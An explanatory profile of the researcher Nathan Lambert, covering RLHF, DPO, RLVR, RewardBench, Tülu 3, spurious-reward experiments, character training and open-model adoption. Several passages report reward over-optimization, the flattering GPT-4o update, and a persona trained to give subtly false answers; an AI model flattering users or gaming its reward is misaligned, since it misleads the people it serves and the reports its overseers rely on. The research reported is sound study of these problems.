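# Nathan Lambert: post-training research, open models and criticism of AI policy built on catastrophic risk

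## Nathan Lambert's career, his newsletter and the basics of post-training

Nathan Lambert is an American machine-learning researcher who specializes in post-training, which is everything developers do after a language model's initial training on large amounts of text to make it follow instructions, reason or behave in a chosen way. Until June 2026 he led post-training of the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. He now directs another non-profit, Trillium Labs. He also writes the newsletter Interconnects and has written a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first version of ChatGPT.

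Lambert appeals to readers largely because he trains models himself and can talk about it, while most people who train the strongest models work for companies that publish little. In testimonials on the Interconnects about page, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, calls it the best blog on RLHF, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee recommends it as commentary from someone whose day job is training AI models.

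### Career

Lambert described his career in the Interconnects post *Farewell Ai2* (2026). He studied electrical engineering and arrived at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2017 for a PhD on microelectromechanical systems (machines with moving parts at the scale of a computer chip). There he decided that AI was obviously the thing to work on. Prominent Berkeley researchers such as Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel declined to advise him. One of Levine's postdoctoral researchers took him on in 2018 or 2019, and he finished his PhD in 2022 with a background in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

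Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, hired Lambert in May 2022. By his own account, he wasted his time there until OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Suddenly many people wanted to know what RLHF was, and Lambert knew the reinforcement-learning part. He wrote "Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)" for the company's blog with Louis Castricato, Leandro von Werra and Alex Havrilla. The post went viral, and Hugging Face had him form an RLHF team. He learned the natural-language processing part in the following year.

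In the summer of 2023 he gave a tutorial on RLHF at a machine-learning conference in Hawaii, where he met Luca Soldaini of Ai2 and heard that the institute was hiring. He started that October. At Ai2 he built RewardBench, a test for reward models, and then led the post-training work on Tülu 3 and Olmo. To get Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 finished, he sent 40 per cent more Slack messages than anyone else at the institute, which won him an award called "The Cat Herder". He thinks he gets more recognition for Ai2's success than he deserves. He attributes part of his rise to timing, because many senior scientists stopped publishing when they joined closed companies, just as public interest in AI surged, and a few younger ones who still published became prominent.

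After Olmo 3 came out in November 2025, Lambert never got another big post-training project started at Ai2. When he left, he thought fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind the companies' recipes as they had ever been, and said he would like to fix that. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (30 November 2026), he described Trillium Labs as his "new post-training non-profit". The post also lists questions he considers badly underexplored, including how to shape a model's personality, how to build open environments for reinforcement learning, and how to predict what a larger training run will gain.

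### Interconnects

Lambert started his newsletter, Interconnects, as a hobby and made it a weekly commitment soon after ChatGPT appeared. It has since published more than 300 posts. Subscribers get one to three a week, a mix of essays, reviews of new models, interviews with researchers and surveys of open models. Lambert uses language models to copy-edit his posts but not to write them.

In Interconnects' *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026), he reported over 70,000 subscribers and about 900 paying ones. He describes his core readers as researchers at AI companies, investors, policymakers and students who hope to join them, and he would rather keep that audience than widen it. He calls his writing "a bit raw" and wants it to show how his thinking develops, so his posts are often first reactions to models released a few days earlier. He has reached a wider audience through Lex Fridman's popular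 long-form interview podcast, where he appeared in 2025 and 2026. In the later episode, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, Fridman introduced him as the author of "the definitive book" on RLHF.

Lambert says he wants his newsletter and other work to explain clearly how the most advanced models are changing, help a varied ecosystem of open models grow, and build institutions that carry on both. The second goal makes him a participant in much of what he reports on.

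Since June 2026 he has also been a paid adviser to Arcee AI, which builds open-weight models, and Mercor, which supplies AI developers with experts who produce and check training data. Lambert says that he took the roles to learn how leading companies approach post-training, and that he would quit if he felt unable to speak his mind. Both firms stand to gain if the market for open models and for post-training grows, and he writes about both subjects. On Interconnects he has also disclosed that he had a paid advisory role at the investment firm Tola Capital in 2024, that he invests only in index funds, and that he has no advertising income. In mid-2026 the newsletter's bank account had been near zero for months, because he spends what it earns on running it.

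### How RLHF works

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. Lambert illustrates this in the RLHF Book, the free web edition of his textbook, with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Before any post-training, Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant breeding and other fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 made by post-training the same model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

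RLHF in its classic form takes three steps. First, developers train the model to imitate good answers, many of them written by people. This teaches it the question-and-answer format and some basic skills. OpenAI needed only about 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern.

Then they train a reward model. The language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, a person marks which is better, and the reward model learns from many such choices to give any answer a single score. Choices are usually linked to scores by the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities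 fit the choices people made.

In the last step the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert writes the goal of this step as a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model at the start of this step. The first term, E[r(x, y)], is the expected reward, which is the average score of the model's answers. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of π₀, and it is zero when they haven't changed. The developers choose the number β, which sets how heavily the divergence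 is penalized.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the preferences of the people whose choices it was trained on. If the language model is optimized too strongly for the score, it learns to produce answers that score well for poor reasons, commonly their length. This is called over-optimization, where the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to track falls. The optimal solution to the formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If two answers start equally likely and one scores one point higher, the higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. A smaller β also amplifies the effect of any mistake in the scores.

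Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023, has the same goal and uses the same pairs of answers, but it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Because the scores determine the best model, DPO can work backwards and infer scores by comparing a model's probabilities with those it started from. Training then adjusts the probabilities directly so that the better answer in each pair gets the higher score.

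DPO mattered because it needed little compute and was fairly easy to get working. When it appeared, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most public models described as "aligned" had only been through the first step, as Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his online course. Researchers didn't find the right data and settings until the autumn of 2023. Zephyr-Beta from Hugging Face and Tülu 2 from Ai2 then showed that the method worked, and much more research followed. Lambert points out that DPO usually learns from answers that earlier or other models wrote, and that it often makes both answers in a pair less likely, the worse one more so. He suggests that these weaknesses may explain why full reinforcement learning can do better, though he thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the data and the starting model.

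RLHF is now one part of post-training. Developers also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards an answer only when a program can check that it is correct, as with arithmetic or code. When a program cannot check the answer, they still depend on scores from a trained reward model.

### Doubts about measuring preferences

Lambert was asking what that score represents while RLHF was still new to most of the field. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the method's parts to philosophy, economics, psychology and control theory. Its optimization methods come from control problems in which an engineer can define success exactly, such as moving a robot with the least energy, but RLHF applies them to language, where nobody can define success that precisely. The paper sets out the premises this transfer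 depends on: that human preferences exist and can be measured, that a higher score means better behaviour, and that one model can combine many people's preferences.

On measurement, Lambert and colleagues mainly criticize the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem says that a single numerical scale can represent a person's preferences if they meet certain conditions of consistency. One condition is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Lambert and colleagues doubt that the preferences of people who label training data meet such conditions. Labelers' choices can depend on how the options appear on screen, and their preferences may shift as they work through a long series of examples that the training treats as independent.

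Combining different people's preferences is a separate difficulty. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable fairness conditions. Developers can still build a reward model, but its ranking has to violate at least one of those conditions, and they seldom say which. The economist John Harsanyi proposed getting around Arrow's result by assuming that one person's gain can be compared with another's. The paper notes that his proposal has inspired a good deal of work on AI safety, but the assumption is disputed.

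The authors ran no experiments, and their argument does not show that RLHF fails, since a score that follows people's preferences loosely can still improve a chatbot. They cite earlier studies in which reward models agreed with human judgements only about 60 to 75 per cent of the time. That could mean the models were badly trained or that people disagree with each other, so the authors ask developers to find out. They ask who labels the data, whether paid workers report their own preferences or follow the instructions, and whether a question about health should count the same as one about food. Outsiders could check very little of this because companies rarely released their reward models at the time, and RewardBench was partly a response to that problem.

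Lambert had already worked with Thomas Krendl Gilbert, the second author of that paper, on systems that keep changing after release. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a new kind of documentation for these systems, the Reward Report, and *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) turned it into a template. A Model Card, the usual document for a released model, describes the model at one moment. A Reward Report records what a system optimizes for, why its designers chose that goal, what they expect to happen and what evidence would prove them wrong. The designers update it whenever they change the system or its behaviour surprises them.

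A running record can capture feedback, in which a system's effects change the data it later uses. In one of the paper's examples, predictive policing software sends more patrols to districts with more recorded arrests. The patrols make further arrests there, which become the data for the next round. A description of the software on its first day would miss this. Gilbert and colleagues filled in sample reports for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, and for a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic-control project. These show that the format can be used, but a template cannot ensure that a company would record evidence against its own product.

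### The textbook

Lambert's book has a chapter on the nature of preferences that takes up the themes of the 2023 paper. Most of the rest is practical. He bought the book's web address in May 2024 to document methods he couldn't find explained online, such as character training, which is post-training aimed at a model's personality and manner. The first half covers instruction tuning, reward models, reinforcement learning and DPO. Later chapters cover preference data, training on the output of other models, tool use, over-optimization and evaluation.

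Manning published the 312-page print edition, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in July 2026. It has seventeen chapters. The publisher's page gives the subtitle as "LLM alignment and post-training", but Lambert gave it as *Aligning and Post-training LLMs* when he announced the book in August. In the announcement, an Interconnects post titled *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, he conceded that the book's title is "a little outdated", since it covers much more than RLHF. The text remains free online, along with code and about twelve hours of lectures. He recommends it to people who already have a degree in computer science.

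The foreword describes the problem Lambert set out to fix. A technique becomes standard inside a few companies but gets only a paragraph in a paper. A year later, another team spends four months working out what someone could have explained in an afternoon.

### Open weights, open source and the licences between

How much outsiders can work out about a model depends on what its developer releases. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Lambert distinguished open-weight models from open-source, or fully open, models. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot AI's Kimi. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so other researchers can reproduce it, change how it was made and study the result. Examples include Olmo, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and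 SmolLM from Hugging Face. Models such as Claude and GPT are in neither category because customers can reach them only through the developer's own service.

He treats openness as a spectrum because many releases fall between these two. His main example is NVIDIA's Nemotron family, for which the company publishes much of the training data, but not all of it. A researcher can learn far more from Nemotron than from weights alone, but still cannot rebuild it exactly.

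Licences are a further complication. MIT and Apache 2.0, two standard software licences, let anyone use, modify and sell a model as long as they keep the licence notice. DeepSeek uses MIT and Qwen uses Apache 2.0. Other developers write their own terms, which Lambert does not count as open-source licences. For example, a company that sells access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires products to display the words "Built with Llama", and several licences forbid particular uses. Limits on who may use a model, or for what, conflict with the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative has maintained since 1998 and which rules out discrimination against people or fields of use. Lambert adds that the branding rules have mostly not taken hold and that courts have not tested many of the other terms.

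However, a permissive licence does not make a model fully open. DeepSeek's licence lets a business do almost anything with the weights, but a scientist who wants to know which training data produced a particular behaviour needs the data itself. Lambert and his colleagues at Ai2 could study that kind of question with Olmo, whose training data is public.

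## What his training experiments found

### From robots to reward models

Lambert studied the problem of stand-in goals in robotics before he worked on language models. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper from his PhD, examines a common way of controlling a robot, in which a program learns a dynamics model that predicts how the robot will move after a given command. The controller then uses those predictions to choose the commands that should earn the most reward. Developers train the dynamics model for accuracy because they want the robot to do its task, but the paper uses simulated control tasks to argue that a more accurate model can fail to improve the robot's performance. For example, a model of a walking robot could be accurate over thousands of ordinary steps but wrong about the moment when the robot starts to fall, which is when the controller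 most needs it. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Wei, Lambert and colleagues, surveys the proposed remedies and describes the best way to learn such a model as still an open question.

RLHF has the same two-part design, with a reward model in place of the dynamics model. The reward model can be right about nearly all the pairs it learned from but wrong about the unusual answers a language model produces when trained for a higher score. Over-optimization begins with these errors, which also make reward models harder to test than they seem.

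### RewardBench

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first benchmark for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model scores both answers and passes if it scores the better one higher, so random guessing would get 50 per cent. In the coding items, the worse answer contains a bug. In some of the safety items, the better answer is a refusal, while in others the worse answer is a needless refusal.

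RewardBench soon became much less useful for choosing between the best reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results in RLHF. Lambert's group later saw signs that developers had tuned their models to the benchmark.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), with Lambert as senior author, made the test harder. Most items now have one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25 per cent. About 70 per cent of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them. The test covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and "ties", which are questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward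 model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. The best model in the paper averaged 84 per cent but scored only 66 per cent on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it works in practice. In one experiment, a language model wrote 16 answers to each question and a reward model picked the best. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. In the other, they used 17 reward models for full RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The benchmark could identify poor reward models, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 gave similar results. Some of the top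 scorers barely helped, because they were built on a different model from the one being trained.

Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading that reward model. As in the robotics work, a more accurate predictor did not reliably produce a better-trained model.

### Tülu 3

Tülu 2 and Zephyr showed that DPO worked. By Lambert's account on Interconnects, Tülu 2 was also the first public model to use it well at 70 billion parameters. A comparison of DPO and PPO that Lambert co-wrote found that reward models with quite different accuracy gave similar results in PPO.

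His largest project, Tülu 3, combined several methods to post-train Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, with the goal of beating Meta's own post-trained versions. Because both sets of models started from the same base, comparing them isolates the effect of post-training better than most model comparisons do.

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated answers to about 940,000 prompts. Some prompts came from real users and public datasets, and GPT-4o generated others using different personas to vary the problems. The team removed data that overlapped with its tests.

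The second stage was DPO on roughly 350,000 pairs of answers, some of them written by the Tülu model itself. The team also tried PPO with a reward model it had not tuned. PPO scored slightly lower and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one. The team concedes that more tuning might have improved PPO, but DPO allowed it to run many more experiments.

The third stage was RLVR, a name that the paper coined. It keeps the RLHF objective but puts a checking program, v, in place of the reward model:

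maximize E[v(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

v(x, y) = 10 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

The training set had about 30,000 prompts. Half were school and competition mathematics with known answers, and half were requests with a condition a program can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. Earlier researchers had trained models this way on mathematics alone, while Tülu 3 made the method one stage in training a general assistant.

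Suppose the prompt is: "Mia buys 7 packs of 12 pencils and gives away 15. How many are left?" The correct answer is 69. The model might write four solutions:

| Sampled solution | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 15 = 69 | 69 | 10 |
| 7 × 12 = 84, then forgets the pencils given away | 84 | 0 |
| 7 × 12 = 82, and 82 − 15 = 67 | 67 | 0 |
| 7 × 12 = 74, and 74 − 15 = 69 | 69 | 10 |

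PPO compares each reward with an estimate of the reward the model usually gets on this prompt. If the estimate is 5, training makes the first and fourth solutions more likely and the other two less likely. The fourth solution gets full reward despite containing two mistakes that cancel out, because the checker looks only at the final number. Over many problems, bad arithmetic will usually give wrong answers, so training can still make correct arithmetic more likely.

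Lambert and colleagues report these average scores on their main set of tests. The 405B averages come from a slightly different set, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Parameters | Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tülu 3 after fine-tuning | Tülu 3 after DPO | Tülu 3 after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 62.9 | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| 70 billion | 74.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| 405 billion | 79.0 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

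Tülu 3 beat Meta's post-training by about two points at all three sizes. At the smallest size, most of the lead came from three tests, covering factual recall, chat and safety, while Llama stayed ahead on general knowledge and coding. Ai2 used these tests to guide its choices during development, which favours Tülu, though the team held back a second set of tests until the end.

Most of the improvement after fine-tuning came from DPO. RLVR, the part that made the paper famous, added 0.4 points to the 8B model's average score and nothing to the 70B model's. Its effect was clearer on the skills it targeted. The 8B model's score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on school mathematics, and the 405B model's rose from 59.9 to 67.3 on competition problems.

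Over-optimization still occurred when a program checked answers exactly. When the team lowered β, which let the model move further from its starting point, its average score across all tests usually fell, even as it improved at the mathematics it was practising. The reward measured that skill accurately but did not measure any others. Adding a reward model's scores to the checker's did not help and made the results noisier.

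### Olmo 2 and Olmo 3

Tülu 3 was open about its post-training, but Meta had not released the data used to train its base model. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) applied the Tülu 3 recipe to a fully open base model.

Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, at 7 and 32 billion parameters. It includes "Think" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, and "Instruct" models, which answer directly. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the 32B Think model as the strongest fully open thinking model of its time. It performed nearly as well as Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on a sixth as much text. Another version, RL-Zero, skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so researchers can study how the original training data affects the results.

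Lambert thinks Ai2 was too slow to react to reasoning models, given that it had been doing similar work with Tülu 3. When he left in June 2026, he wrote on Interconnects that fully open recipes were still "falling further behind". He said companies were improving quickly at on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's feedback on its own answers, and at training for long tasks that involve tools. The scores of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are now mainly of historical interest, but other researchers still build on their data and code.

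### Rewards that should not have worked

RLVR spread quickly, and many academic papers reported large gains from it, often with little or no correct data. Most used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which Lambert co-wrote, tested how bad the rewards could get before the gains disappeared.

Lambert and his co-authors trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems in separate runs, changing only how they rewarded its answers. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points. Rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding each answer at random with a 50 per cent chance by 21.4, and rewarding any answer placed in the required answer box, right or wrong, by 13.8.

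The same rules mostly failed on other model families. Ai2's OLMo 2 models improved substantially only when the rewards were correct, and Llama models gained little or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong. Shao and colleagues also reran two published methods that had improved Qwen models using very little correct data, and these often failed to improve other models.

The researchers traced much of the difference to a habit that Qwen2.5-Math had before this training began. It wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It was right 61 per cent of the time with code and 28 per cent without. Training with bad rewards raised the share of solutions with code above 90 per cent. To test whether the habit caused the gains, the researchers made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python."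 That sentence alone raised its score by 15 points. It lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which lacked this skill, by more than 21 points.

Random rewards remain puzzling because they contain no information about which solutions are good. Lambert says he mostly helped with this part of the project in his May 2025 post, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. The team used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If coin flips decided the rewards for the four pencil solutions, each solution's reward would be as likely to be above the average as below it, and the effects should cancel over time.

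However, GRPO also limits, or "clips", how much each update can change the probability of a word. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, a word with a probability of 80 per cent can rise to 96 per cent, while a word at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen was writing code. When they removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and performance rose or fell by chance from run to run.

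Other researchers dispute how much this explains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results on Qwen to contamination, meaning the model had already seen test problems in training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also points to memory, and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) doubts that contamination fully explains the results. The researchers believe their training data did not overlap with Qwen's, and they find that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

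The original experiments contain some evidence that Qwen relied on memory. It could still solve familiar problems when the numbers changed, but it stopped using code when the wording of the story changed. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest held after the cutoff for all the models' training data, correct rewards worked clearly better than the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Lambert suspects that Qwen was trained on near-copies of the test questions, but says that nobody can know without the training data.

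Whoever is right, a higher score on one model family cannot show that a new reward works, because random rewards can raise it too. In June 2025 Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work, but in their February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation and say that such gains do not reflect real improvements in capability.

### Character training

Unlike mathematics, a model's personality has no correct answers, and in early 2025 almost nobody outside the large companies had published on how to shape one. In his February 2025 post *Character training*, Lambert called the methods "dark arts that are largely undocumented". He suggested that companies had little reason to explain them because the field moves fast, rivals could copy the result and users had no good way to measure the differences.

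Lambert co-authored *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which presented the first open method for character training. The team wrote a "constitution" for each of 11 personas, including humorous, loving, sycophantic and deliberately harmful ones. Each constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for the humorous persona.

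A larger model then answered many prompts while following the constitution, and the model in training answered them without it. The researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own. Next, the partly trained model produced 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too. They repeated the process on small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

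One experiment tested whether the character would last. The original model answered a question in its usual voice, and the trained model then continued after the prompt "Tell me more". A separate classifier was scored on how well it recognized the persona, with 1 as a perfect score. Scores for the three models ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 after DPO alone, and from 0.86 to 0.95 with the self-written data. The trained characters also persisted better than characters set by written instructions when users told the model to stop role-playing.

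Maiya and colleagues conclude that the training barely affects general ability, except with the harmful persona, which they had trained to give subtly false answers. However, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to about 47.5 with both of the benevolent personas they tested. The judgements of character are also somewhat circular, because the model that wrote the "better" answers also judged which traits a trained model had chosen to show and which answers were more coherent. The researchers acknowledge this risk and say that human raters would strengthen the findings.

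### The sycophantic GPT-4o and published model specifications

Character training had become a public issue a few months earlier. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

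Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributed the flattery of OpenAI's model largely to ordinary over-optimization. People click thumbs-down when something has gone wrong, but he doubted that a thumbs-up is as good a sign of quality. He argued that when training combines several rewards, the model will improve on whichever is easiest. He rejected the theory that OpenAI had deliberately made the model flattering to keep people using it, and said the staff who train model behaviour at the leading companies weren't thinking about engagement.

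His diagnosis fits OpenAI's account, but neither he nor OpenAI published an experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said changes to memory and newer data may also have contributed. A company that trains on approval can end up with an ingratiating product even if no one intended it.

Lambert concluded from the case that every leading AI company should publish a model specification, a document describing how the developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that models should not be sycophantic, so outsiders could see that the update had failed by the company's own standard. Without such a document, they cannot easily tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. Lambert contrasts this with Google's Gemini, which had caused an outcry by forcing diversity into historical subjects where it was inaccurate.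 He thinks people would have forgiven this far more readily if Google had already said publicly that it wanted historical accuracy.

Lambert would rather developers publish a specification than a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. This is because developers adjust a system prompt until the model passes their tests, while a specification gives a rough idea of what those tests are. However, a specification cannot ensure that anyone runs the tests. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy, but its release process did not include a test for it until the company promised to add one.

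User approval is also a poor guide to when to retire a model's personality. In *Lecture 13* of his course, Lambert recounts how OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying users within about a day, after people who had grown attached to it protested.

### From small models to large ones

Lambert's published experiments are small by the standards of the leading companies. The final RLVR run for Tülu 3 took 65 hours on 8 GPUs for the smallest model and 46 hours on 256 GPUs for the largest. The character-training models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. In his May 2025 post on random rewards, Lambert guessed that OpenAI had used 1 to 3 per cent of its total computing to post-train o1, its first reasoning model, and 10 to 30 per cent for o3, a successor. He stressed that he had no evidence for these figures.

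Some findings do not require large experiments. One model that improves when trained on random rewards is enough to refute the assumption that improvement proves the reward was good. A small experiment can also show that a method can work, or reveal a flaw in a benchmark that larger developers also use.

Scale matters much more for what Lambert calls the elicitation theory, the claim that post-training only brings out abilities a model already has. The random-reward results support it strongly, but Shao and colleagues limit the claim to the amounts of computing that open projects use. Lambert thought the theory explained most results until o3, which searched the web in ways that he doubted anyone could have taught by writing examples. He also quoted Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who pointed out that reinforcement learning had taught programs to play Go and chess better than any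 human. Those games have an exact measure of success, so they show that the method can teach new skills, but not that it will do so where success is harder to define.

By November 2026 Lambert was describing post-training, a fairly light process only 18 months earlier, as the main source of progress in the most advanced models. Most of his own published experiments come from that earlier period, and companies have released few controlled results from the larger runs that followed.

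## What he infers from released models and how widely they are used

Lambert has to make inferences about companies' private large training runs using released models, published papers, rumours and records of use. Some of his guesses can now be compared with what developers later revealed.

### Q*, o1 and DeepSeek R1

In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a method called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") that could solve school-level mathematics, and that some staff saw it as a possible breakthrough. The public knew little beyond the name. Two days later, Lambert (2023) offered a detailed guess in _The Q* hypothesis_.

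He began with the name. In reinforcement learning, a Q-value estimates how much reward an action will eventually bring, and A* is a classic algorithm for searching a graph. A language model has no obvious graph to search, so Lambert settled on steps of reasoning as what to search. In a technique called tree-of-thoughts, a model writes several possible first steps, then several continuations of each, forming a tree of partial solutions. A process reward model then scores every step, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the finished answer. In the pencil problem described earlier, a process reward model could mark down the solution that got 7 × 12 wrong and reached 69 by luck. Lambert thought OpenAI would train its model on the scored paths with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored answers without generating new ones during training.

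He had some published evidence for this. OpenAI had found earlier that year that scoring each step during training worked much better than scoring the final answer, and a model trained this way solved 78 per cent of a sample of competition problems. People had supplied 800,000 labels for that work. Lambert guessed that AI would now do the labelling, which would explain why Reuters had mentioned "vast computing resources". He had already dropped an earlier theory, in which the search ran over turns of a conversation, and he admitted that building such a system was well beyond his experience.

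By December 2024, Lambert thought that OpenAI's o1, released that September, wrote one long chain of reasoning, and that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught it to check and correct itself along the way. He had rejected many outsiders' assumption that o1 searched through alternatives before answering. His team had just released Tülu 3, so he had his own experiments with RLVR to draw on.

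DeepSeek's paper on R1, published in January 2025, supported the simpler explanation. DeepSeek took a base model and rewarded it for correct final answers and for laying out its reasoning in the required format. That alone raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6 to 71 per cent. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added a small set of worked examples before this stage, and more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after it. It had also tried process reward models and tree search, but abandoned the first because intermediate steps were too hard to judge reliably, and the second because there were too many possible continuations. The day after the release, Lambert wrote on Interconnects that R1 was a true replication of o1.

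His 2023 guess was therefore right about the general direction, reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning with large amounts of machine-generated text. Its two specifics, the tree and the step-by-step scores, turned out to be unnecessary. R1 does not show whether OpenAI ever used them, and OpenAI has not published how it trained o1 or explained what Q* was.

### Llama 4 and the ATOM Project

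Lambert is also wary of the scores companies advertise. Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. In April 2025 Meta promoted Llama 4 with a score near the top of the ranking, but the score came from an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that Meta had not released. Lambert said Meta should have released the model it advertised. He added that other developers had made their models worse at mathematics and coding by tuning them for Arena.

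Llama had been the default American open model, but its users soon left. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Llama's share of open-model use fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most-used open models each month, so zero means no Llama model was in the top ten.

That summer several Chinese companies released very capable open models in quick succession. In response, Lambert launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025. Its founding essay argued that the United States had lost its lead in open models to China and needed American labs dedicated to building them, with more than 10,000 advanced chips. Supporters included Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, and the investor Bill Gurley. Lambert's concern is partly about science. He argued in his Harvard lecture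 that the United States is losing its hold on the research that builds on AI models because it keeps its best ones closed.

Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face for *The ATOM Report*. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and the gap then grew quickly.

| Home of the developer | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 |
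|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

Other measures moved the same way. In February 2026, 70 per cent of new derivatives, or models adapted from existing ones, started from a Chinese model. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of open-model use rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026.

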